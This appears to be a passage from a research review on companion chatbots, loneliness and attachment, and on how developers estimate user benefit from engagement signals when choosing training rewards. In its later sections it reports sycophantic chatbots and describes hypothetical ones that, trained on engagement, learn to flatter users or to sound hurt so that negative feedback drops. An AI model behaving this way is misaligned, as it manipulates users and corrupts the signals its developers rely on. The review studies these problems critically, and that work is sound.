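In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but this advantage shrank quickly, to 4 points by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. A developer who compared the two in a single conversation, as preference training does, would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the relationship-seeking version a month later.

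Wanting rose instead. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations had finished, a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. In a human friendship, excitement can also fade while attachment deepens, but people usually come to feel better understood. In the trial, that feeling declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions.

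### How to read the 23%

Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each participant's liking and wanting of the chatbot changed over time. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more but want it less, and 23% came to want it more but like it less. The researchers describe this last pattern as a signal of dependency forming.

The 23% is a share of everyone in the trial, including people who spent the month debating policy with the coldest version. It also reflects only the direction of each trend, so someone whose sadness rose by one point and whose ratings fell by one point is in the same group as someone who became miserable without a chatbot they no longer enjoyed. Sadness rose for most people in the final week, so 68% of participants counted as wanting the chatbot more.

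The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people given a warm version that discussed emotional topics instead of a cold version that discussed policy, about one more showed it. The second figure is probably the better guide to companion apps, since they offer something close to personal conversation with a warm chatbot.

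Kirk and colleagues added a test that didn't rely on questionnaires. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% stayed. But the rate was also high for the coldest version, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions showed no clear overall difference.

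### Absence of benefit

The health scores combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, and for social health it was −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects. People grew more attached to the warmer chatbots, but the warmth had no detectable benefit or harm to their health. Their mood after each conversation was about 2.5 points better with a warm version, but this advantage also shrank over the month.

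Everyone in the four-week trial talked to a chatbot, so these results compare warm chatbots with cold ones and can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one. To address that question, Kirk and colleagues used a second study, in which 1,506 people had one session with a chatbot and answered questions again about a month later. People in the trial who debated policy every weekday for a month ended with better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who discussed their emotions ended with about the same.

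The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may take time away from more beneficial activities. However, people were not randomly assigned between studies, and those willing to sign up for four weeks of daily conversation may differ from those who agree to one session. The comparison within the trial is firmer because topics were randomly assigned, and people assigned to emotional topics ended 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health than those assigned to policy. That difference is tiny, but it is still surprising that talking about their problems for a month did not help people more than arguing about government policy.

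Another limit is that the steering vector changed more than warmth. When Kirk and colleagues moved it from its coldest test setting to its warmest, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. The trial used less extreme settings, but people may have become attached partly to the model's agreement with them.

### Word games, a stranger and two weeks without AI

Other trials come closer to showing what would have happened without the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

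People who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano calculated the size of the effect by ignoring its direction, so a person who said that Replika had greatly helped their marriage would get the same score as one who said it had greatly harmed theirs.

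The trial was also small. A simple comparison between two groups of about 90 people will reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations but will usually miss anything much smaller. Three weeks with Replika probably didn't greatly change most people's social lives, but the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

*Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, by Li, Folk and colleagues, reports a trial that compared chatting with a chatbot to texting a person. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal.

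Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a person and by around 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, but it expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathy doesn't seem to explain the result. The students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they get to care for someone else.

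There are other explanations. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the human pairs first met briefly in the laboratory, and that a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student could also suggest a coffee or a study group, which Sam could not. Most participants weren't severely lonely at the start. The researchers say the trial doesn't show that chatbots cause harm, and that a companion might do more for isolated older people, who have fewer chances to meet anyone. For someone with nobody to text, the fairer comparison is between the chatbot and the journal, which did equally well.

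Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and blocked more than thirty services in participants' browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. Those participants also saw more people in person and spent no less time working. Two weeks after the fourteen days ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. Their mood and general well-being showed no detectable change.

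Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. An assistant that answers a cooking question well may remove a reason to call a relative, yet the exchange would still count as a success by both usage and user ratings.

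The effect is small, and the trial has weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and some may have expected to become more sociable. Everyone had agreed in advance to stop using AI for $40 a week, an offer that people who depend heavily on AI might refuse. About 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group, possibly because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second less than $6. If contented people in the one-day group were more likely to drop out, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the full group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for dropout, but such adjustments can only account for differences the researchers measured.

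### Flattery and advice over several weeks

Cheng and colleagues had shown that one flattering conversation can make people less willing to make up after a quarrel. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

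People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so the difference seems to be in how they felt about that time. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. A friend who is busy, or who thinks the user is partly to blame, may seem less understanding than a chatbot that always seems to understand.

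Ibrahim and colleagues planned to measure social satisfaction but classed it as exploratory, and the difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. A separate experiment with 1,099 people found no sign that one flattering conversation about a conflict made them blame the other person more. Still, the social satisfaction result suggests that a chatbot can affect relationships without taking time away from them, an effect that counting hours spent with friends would miss.

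When 500 other people tried all three chatbots without labels, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but less likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,302 people in the UK discussed personal matters, such as their health, with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Afterwards, 75% said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers followed up about two weeks after the conversations, and the figure was 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations.

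The participants' well-being did not improve. Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and some would probably have seen a doctor or updated their CV anyway. Two weeks is also a short time for advice to help. A user who slowly repaired a friendship after a painful conversation would have shown little gain by then. But the result weakens one argument for using engagement as a reward, that people who trust a chatbot enough to act on its suggestions must be benefiting from it.

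### Heavy users and the direction of cause

The most widely reported finding in this field is that heavy users of chatbots are lonelier. Much of the evidence comes from a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

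The study did not randomise how long participants talked to ChatGPT. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. That adjustment reduces the problem of reverse causation but does not eliminate it. Suppose some participants went through a break-up during the month, became lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Heavy use would then go with rising loneliness even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

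The trial is less informative about ChatGPT's average effect, because it had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. In the March 2025 version of the paper, they also report that people using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text, after adjusting for time spent.

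This adjustment is awkward because the type of voice affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Someone who talked for five minutes a day was therefore an above-average user in the text group but a below-average one in the expressive-voice group, so comparing the two does not compare similar people. The differences were also small, so the safest conclusion is that the type of voice had no clear effect on loneliness.

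Following people for longer helps to show whether chatbot use comes before isolation or after it. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. 404 Media reports that increased chatbot use predicted slightly more emotional isolation later, and that isolation predicted later chatbot use to a similar degree. Folk said this suggests a feedback loop but cautioned against calling it a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could cause both.

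Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How heavily people used it at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. The link was indirect: heavier initial use predicted sustained heavy use, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Through this link, initial use one standard deviation more intense than average corresponded to well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower, a difference too small for a person to notice.

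Less time with other people in person accounted for much of the association. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it is uncertain which came first. A depressed person may stay at home and talk to Character.AI as a result. Also, 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. People with higher well-being and people who used chatbots intensively were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure.

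### Evidence that companions help

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite, found in experiments that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. This seems to contradict the student trial, in which a stranger helped and the chatbot did not.

Timing probably explains the difference. Li, who led the student trial, told 404 Media that people do feel less lonely if researchers ask them right after a conversation with a chatbot. Her own participants were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. A conversation can bring an hour's relief without changing how lonely someone is two weeks later. That relief is still worth something. A hedonist would count it toward well-being, and a person alone at two in the morning may have no better way to get through the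 night.

A bond with a chatbot may also satisfy a need that loneliness scales don't measure. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds seemed to have their need for care and belonging met more fully, but loneliness differed only weakly between the groups. The survey took place at a single time, so the explanation may instead be that people whose need for closeness is easily met form closer bonds with everything, including chatbots.

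There is also evidence that companions are not unusually addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that in Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up four weeks after the Replika trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. In December 2026, PsyPost reported on a review that found neither true attachment to chatbots nor a distinct addiction to them.

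That conclusion conflicts less with the four-week UK trial than it appears to. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress with one question about feeling sad, and did not diagnose anybody. A person can be a little sad that a series of conversations has ended without being attached the way a child is to a parent. The review is a good reason not to read the 23% as a rate of addiction, but a weaker reason to dismiss the rise in wanting, since even a mild pull could take up a lot of time across many millions of users.

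### Averages and vulnerable people

An average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a few people. If a warm chatbot made 2% of its users worse off by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, well within the range that Kirk and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The trial could equally have missed a large benefit to 2% of users.

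The trials are also poorly suited to finding either group. Their participants were mostly adults who volunteered for paid research, talked for a few minutes a day, and could stop whenever they liked. In the UK trial, every conversation had a button for reporting harm. By contrast, the cases behind public concern include lawsuits over the deaths of young people who had used chatbots heavily. These cases don't establish how often harm occurs or whether the chatbot caused it, but an average across 2,000 adults can't rule out that a chatbot caused harm in such cases.

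Researchers could learn more by recruiting people at higher risk, such as those with severe loneliness or a history of depression, and deciding in advance to analyse them separately. But it would be hard to justify assigning these people a chatbot that might make them worse. Taking a chatbot away for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did, could also harm them by removing the only company they have.

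### Trials of chatbots, not of rewards

Hardly any of this research varies the reward used in training. Researchers changed a chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, instructed it to flatter or challenge people, changed its voice, or took the chatbot away. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot is meant to improve students' well-being. The trial tested the whole app, in which conversations lead into short exercises, so it can't isolate the effect of what the chatbot learned to maximise.

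Applying these results to rewards also requires evidence that a reward would produce the behaviour, and there is some. In the UK trial, engagement was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, at a strength of about 0.5, because the warmest version put people off. Attachment and the intention to seek more AI companionship peaked at the same strength. A developer who tuned warmth to maximise engagement would have chosen the version that people became most attached to, with no detectable gain in their health. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found them becoming more relationship-seeking, with the typical 2025 model at about 0.28. They suspect that training on people's immediate preferences is one cause, but the trend alone can't confirm that.

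Other results fit the step less well. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the expressive voice raised daily use by about 40% over text, with no clear sign that it made people lonelier. In the UK trial, people tired of the warm versions, so a developer who rewarded fourth-week ratings would have had less reason to choose warmth than one who rewarded first-day ratings.

Chai has already compared reward models in a thirty-day experiment, but it measured only use of the app. A direct test of the effect on loneliness would randomly assign users to chatbots that differ only in the reward that shaped them, and give users a loneliness questionnaire at the start, at the end and some months later.

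## Estimating benefit from observed signals

A developer who waits months for loneliness questionnaires can test only a few versions of a chatbot each year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. To decide that quickly, developers have to estimate benefit from signals they can observe early. Every method combines data with an assumption about how those signals relate to benefit, which the data usually can't confirm.

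### Value as a hidden yes-or-no variable

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, replaced a feed's usual score, a weighted sum of predicted responses, with a single probability. They treated value as a latent variable V, equal to 1 if a user values a tweet and 0 if not. Clicks, replies and reposts are evidence about V, much as income is evidence of socio-economic status. The score they wanted was

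P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the tweet)

No log records V, so Milli and colleagues needed an anchor, meaning one observed signal whose relation to value they were willing to assume. They worked with notifications that recommended tweets, which had a "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. They also drew a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it directly influences. Value has an arrow to nearly every behaviour, and opening a tweet has an arrow to replying, because users can't reply to a tweet they haven't opened. The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

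- Whatever else the user did, the chance of pressing the button differs between valued and unvalued tweets.
- Pressing the button doesn't influence any other behaviour in the diagram. This is usually reasonable, because it tends to be the last thing a user does with a tweet.
- Once someone has pressed the button, what they did beforehand gives no further information about value. A press counts the same whether or not the user opened the tweet first.

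Take any pattern of behaviour b, such as opening a tweet and replying to it, and let p be the share of tweets with that pattern that users value. Then

P(press | b) = P(press | b, valued) × p + P(press | b, unvalued) × (1 − p)

The designer can calculate the left-hand side from the log. If the designer also knows the two press rates on the right and they differ, only one value of p fits. Milli and colleagues prove that this determines the probability of value for every pattern of behaviour. The second and third assumptions let them calculate the press rates from the log, the share of all notifications that users value, and how often users open or click valued and unvalued ones.

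Milli and colleagues set the first of these at one half. For the second, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If users opened 10% of the random notifications and 25% of the chosen ones, for example, they would open 10% of unvalued notifications and 40% of valued ones, since those two rates average 25%. The researchers call this a rough heuristic estimate. An algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value, and clicks on clickbait would then count as evidence that people value what they see.

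### What the Twitter model learned

Milli and colleagues fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. The probability of value was 0.5 before any behaviour was taken into account. The table shows how single behaviours changed this probability, in the final model and in an earlier version that ignored the link between opening a tweet and pressing the button.

| What the user did | Earlier version | Final model |
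|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification inside the app | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watched a video in the tweet | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Reposted | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |

The model also picked up combinations of signals that fixed weights would miss. A long stay in the app raised the probability to 0.906 if the user had entered by opening the notification from the home screen. If the user was already in the app when they clicked the notification, the probability was only 0.641, because the tweet probably wasn't the reason they stayed.

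The researchers reported no engagement figures because they expected value to differ from engagement, so a rise in engagement could not show that they had measured value correctly. Instead they checked whether the relationships inside the model make sense, which is one of five kinds of evidence listed in the standards psychologists use for tests. Every behaviour except opting out of notifications should raise the probability of value, and marking a tweet as a favourite should raise it more than a click does. The simplest model, which treated all behaviours as unrelated once value is known, put almost every probability at zero. In the earlier version in the table, clicks and videos counted against a tweet. The researchers then noticed that people often open a tweet to find out whether they want less of it, and they added that link to the diagram to produce the final model.

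Because Milli and colleagues revised the diagram until the results matched their expectations, the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance. Researchers could also compare the scores with users' survey answers, or see whether people complain or leave once the platform ranks by the scores. It also helps to ask people why they do things. People use favourites to bookmark tweets or end conversations politely as well as to show approval, so favourites are a less reliable positive anchor than they seem. The score for replies is also somewhat suspect because people often reply in anger, as Milli and colleagues point out, and someone in the middle of an argument may not think to ask for fewer tweets like the one they are replying to.

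### How much the anchor decides

An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the assumed press rate. Users press the anchor on 8% of items with a certain pattern of behaviour, and never on items they value.

| Assumed press rate on unvalued items | Share of items that are unvalued | Probability of value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 / 0.20 = 40% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0.08 / 0.10 = 80% | 0.2 |
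| 5% | 0.08 / 0.05 = 160% | −0.6 (impossible) |

The same log is consistent with users valuing most of these items or few of them. It rules out only press rates below 8%, so the probability of value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.92. Milli and colleagues also got impossible values. Their simplest model gave a click a probability of −1.194, and they reported such results as zero.

Milli and colleagues derived the press rate for unvalued Twitter notifications by assuming that users valued half of all notifications. They argue that this assumption matters little because changing it only rescales the scores. That is right for ranking if the press rate on unvalued items is the same for every pattern, since a pattern with twice as many presses is then twice as likely to be unvalued, whatever that rate is. But the assumption still matters when a developer is deciding whether to send a notification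 at all, because that decision depends on the actual probability that the user will value it.

The ranking can reverse if people press the button more readily on some kinds of items they don't value than on others. Suppose users of a companion chatbot press "less like this" on 8% of its practical suggestions and 6% of its romantic replies. If they press it on 20% of the messages of each kind that they don't value, the probability of value is 0.6 for practical suggestions and 0.7 for romantic replies, so romantic replies rank higher. But if users feel that pressing the button on a romantic reply would be a rejection, and so press it on only 10% of the ones they don't value, the probability for romantic replies is 0.4. The Twitter model lets the press rate vary with whether someone opened the notification, but it can't adjust for an attachment that the log doesn't record.

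Even a perfect anchor of this kind would measure what people want to see, which may not help them. For example, the user who mocked a friend's singing might have pressed "less like this" on the question that led to the apology.

### Return visits as evidence of usefulness

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a long session can come from an impulsive self as well as a reflective one. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate the two by looking at when people come back. They reason that a gripping but useless session may draw someone back within hours, while a useful one goes on bringing them back for longer. In their model, the rate at which a user visits at a given moment is

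μ + Σ [a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is a baseline rate, and the sum is over all past visits, where s is the time since each one. A session triggers a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through usefulness, and these two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂. The key assumption is that impulse fades faster (β₁ > β₂).

If time is measured in days, β₁ = 4, β₂ = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 0.4, then just after a session, impulse adds 1.6 visits a day to the rate and usefulness adds 0.4. A day later, impulse adds 0.03 and usefulness adds 0.15. A long record of visits therefore contains short spikes from impulse and longer tails from usefulness, and the method estimates which kinds of content produce each. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the method recovers the right values given enough data, provided the two decay rates differ and certain other conditions hold. The platform can then rank content by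 estimated usefulness alone.

The researchers tested this on one simulated user choosing among 1,000 items, with visits generated by their own model. Ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest usefulness possible in the simulation. Ranking by a mixture of impulse and usefulness, which stood in for engagement, achieved only about half as much once the two conflicted even slightly. These results confirm that the calculation works if people behave as the model assumes. But it needs a lot of data. One experiment used about a million visits, which would take someone who opens an app three times a day more than 900 years. A real platform would probably have to pool data from similar users, as the researchers suggest. When impulse and usefulness faded at the same speed, the estimates of the user's tastes were badly wrong even with that many visits.

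A companion chatbot could break the key assumption by creating dependence, which also brings people back. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut their social media use, and weeks after the payments ended, those people were still using it less, so habits don't fade within hours. If a chatbot built up a nightly habit, people would keep returning for a long time, and the method would count those visits as evidence of usefulness. It would also underestimate the benefit to someone who got help wording a message to their sister and then had no reason to come back.

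The proof also requires that what the system shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. A chatbot that greets someone with "I missed you last night" violates this condition. Agarwal and colleagues expect their method to be a better guide than engagement on average, because other research has found that usefulness and long-term retention are correlated. That expectation seems reasonable for a news feed but much less safe for a product that people may return to out of loneliness.

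### Predicting a later outcome from early ones

If a developer can measure loneliness six months later for some users, they can use those users' data to estimate the effect on others. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early outcomes into a prediction of the later one. Researchers first fit a formula that predicts the later outcome from the early ones, using data on people for whom both are known. This data need not come from an experiment. Researchers then apply the formula to everyone in an experiment that has produced only early outcomes so far, and compare the average predictions for treated and untreated people.

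This gives the right answer under three assumptions. Assignment in the experiment must be random, or as good as random once researchers adjust for people's characteristics. The early outcomes must capture every way in which the treatment affects the later outcome, which is Prentice's criterion. And the relationship between early and later outcomes must be the same in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Researchers cannot test these assumptions using the two datasets.

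Athey and colleagues checked the method on nine years of data from a job-training programme in California. They hid the later results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters of outcomes there, using a formula fitted to data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. The predicted effect on employment was close to the real one, and its standard errors were 35% smaller. They hope researchers will build a library of such formulas, each checked against many programmes of the same type.

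For a companion chatbot, suppose the developer surveyed past users in their second week and again after six months. Each extra weekly meeting with friends in week two predicted loneliness 0.4 points lower at six months, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each extra point for feeling understood predicted loneliness 0.2 points lower. A new version of the chatbot reduces meetings by 0.5 a week and raises the feeling of being understood by 1.5 points. The predicted effect on loneliness is

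(−0.5 × −0.4) + (1.5 × −0.2) = 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1

so the new version seems to help slightly. But past users may have felt understood mainly because they had understanding friends. If the new version produces the same feeling by flattering people, and that has no lasting effect on loneliness, the true effect is +0.2 and users end up lonelier. Athey and colleagues give a similar example about advertising. Clicks predict purchases when the adverts are informative, and stop predicting them when the new treatment is clickbait. Adding a second signal, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the error but may not remove it.

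Hidden common causes, such as how many free evenings people have, are another source of error. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that these causes make the index overestimate long-term effects and can even lead to the surrogate paradox, with engagement rising while retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for data with hidden common causes.

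The index has predicted business results fairly well. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared early conclusions from the index at Netflix with the effects measured after two months, and the two agreed about 95% of the time. Agreement was easier because most tests showed no significant effect. Of the changes judged beneficial using the index, 79% also had a significant benefit at two months, and the index identified 65% of all the changes with a significant benefit at two months. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy trained on an index of 18-month revenue did well, while one trained directly on the first six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy.

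A developer can follow up with some users to correct the prediction for the rest. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) explains that any bias in the prediction formula carries over to the index, and compares the index with methods that measure that bias using people whose later outcomes are known. In the chatbot example, the developer could give a six-month questionnaire to a random tenth of the people in the experiment. If the index predicted −0.1 for them but their loneliness rose by 0.2 relative to the comparison group, the developer would add 0.3 to the prediction for everyone. The correction would be uncertain if the follow-up included few people.

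### Asking people

Surveys can detect when people engage with content they don't want. According to Social Media Today, Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, compares some popular content to a car crash that people can't look away from, though most would say no if asked whether they wanted to see another. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already asking users questions about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. Few people see these questions, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered.

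The predictions are weak. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so a post with a prediction one standard deviation above average would typically get an answer only a fifth of a standard deviation above average. Weak predictions can still improve a feed when they are applied to millions of ranking choices. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

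Survey answers depend heavily on wording. People answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world, so whoever writes the question is partly choosing a definition of value. Many people also rate almost anything four or five out of five, so YouTube has offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out.

Buttons for negative feedback, like the one Milli and colleagues used as an anchor, are informative but rarely used. In a Facebook analysis, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When the company used these reactions to predict what people would dislike, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. However, some people use such buttons strategically, for instance by reporting a rival's posts to get them demoted.

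Later work has given surveys a larger role in ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on survey answers about whether videos matched people's interests. According to Social Media Today, Meta put the match at 48.3% before it used the surveys and at more than 70% afterwards, and engagement and retention also rose. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) links a survey measure of individual posts to whether people keep using a platform. In large experiments, using this measure raised engagement and retention and reduced exposure to low-quality content. Both projects used surveys to find content that people are glad to come back for. This is an improvement on clicks, but it doesn't show that anyone was better off.

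Effects beyond the platform are much harder to produce. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move well-being and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in well-being between them and a group who had gone six months without it. Hiding the number of likes on Instagram reduced unfavourable comparisons with other people by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. These experiments can miss effects that spread from person to person, so they don't prove that feeds have no effect on well-being. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a field experiment with 9,386 social media users in which reordering feeds with five new algorithms reduced polarization without lowering engagement.

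One platform at the workshop could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but struggled to raise general well-being, and concluded that "a narrow scope works." A companion chatbot's developer might likewise learn more by asking users whether they called their sister this week than how their life is going.

### When a new policy changes what the signals mean

These estimates describe the replies that the current system sends, and they can fail once training changes those replies, as correlations do under Goodhart's law. Suppose a companion chatbot gives useful replies 95% of the time and flattering ones 5% of the time. Users say thank you after 30% of the useful replies and 60% of the flattering ones. About 90% of thanks follow useful replies, so a developer could reasonably take thanks as a sign of benefit.

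The developer now trains the chatbot to earn thanks, and it learns to give flattering replies 90% of the time. Users say thank you after 57% of replies, up from about 32%, but only 5% of those thanks follow a useful reply. Users respond to each kind of reply as they did before, but more of the replies are now flattering.

Training can also change how people respond. In the anchor example, users pressed the button on 8% of all items and on 20% of the items they didn't value, which implied a 0.6 probability that they valued an item. A chatbot trained to raise that probability might learn to sound hurt when someone presses the button. If users then pressed it half as often, on 4% of items, the old formula would give 0.8, though they valued no more of the replies than before. Milli and colleagues suggest refitting their model regularly, which helps when, for example, videos start to play automatically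 and watching one is no longer much evidence that the user values it. Refitting doesn't help if the anchor's meaning has changed, because the method takes that meaning as given.

Sigerson and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary product experiments. A team might notice that engagement after seven days predicts engagement after sixty, then send everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications raise the early measure, but it no longer predicts the later one as it did before. Most of the experts at their workshop thought that an index works only for experiments like the ones it was learned from, so an index learned from changes to notifications could mislead a team that changes ranking. They preferred indices learned from past experiments to ones learned from ordinary usage data, though few platforms have run enough long experiments to do this.

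The experts also thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, and that the early value of an outcome is often among the best predictors of its later value. That would favour using a two-week loneliness score rather than an elaborate index to predict later loneliness. But their evidence concerns use and revenue, and their list of exceptions includes changes to content quality, which is what a new chatbot policy affects most.

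A developer can limit the damage by changing the policy in small steps and checking the estimate after each. To check it, the developer can give loneliness questionnaires to a random sample of people who were given the new version, including those who have stopped opening the app, and compare their answers with the estimate's predictions. Including them matters because short experiments tend to over-represent very active users, as Sigerson and colleagues note, and people who have given up on a chatbot produce no signals.

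## What the reward should track

A developer who can predict how lonely a user will be in six months still has to decide whether to train a companion chatbot to reduce that loneliness. Researchers and companies have proposed other aims. The reward could be based on later outcomes in the user's life, the user's judgement in hindsight, or a weighted sum of engagement and other terms. The developer could also keep rewarding engagement but limit the harm it may cause, or leave well-being out of the reward and train the chatbot to follow standards of conduct.

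The choice of reward matters when, for example, a lonely user who has missed two choir rehearsals tells a chatbot that they may give up choir because talking to it is easier. The chatbot can comfort the user by agreeing that a quiet night in sounds better, or encourage them by asking what went wrong at choir and suggesting one more try. If comfort keeps the user talking for 40 minutes and encouragement for 20, a reward based on minutes favours comfort.

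### Later outcomes

The most direct approach is to reward what happens after the conversation. Weeks or months later, the developer asks the user whether they regret what they did, whether they have made progress towards their goals, and how connected they feel to other people. If the choir user went back and made friends, encouragement earns the higher reward even though the conversation was shorter and less pleasant.

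Anderson and colleagues make the fullest case for this. They want companies to offer at least one widely accessible mode, which users opt into, trained and tested for long-term well-being. Ordinary preference training would remain for coding, summarising and similar tasks. They organise the design around three questions:

- When does the developer measure success? At present it is usually at the end of a reply. The new mode would judge the whole course of a user's conversations by later clarity, regret and progress.
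- Whose interests count? The mode would look beyond the current user's satisfaction, adding limits on harm to other people and checks on whether some groups of users get more agreement or more challenge than others.
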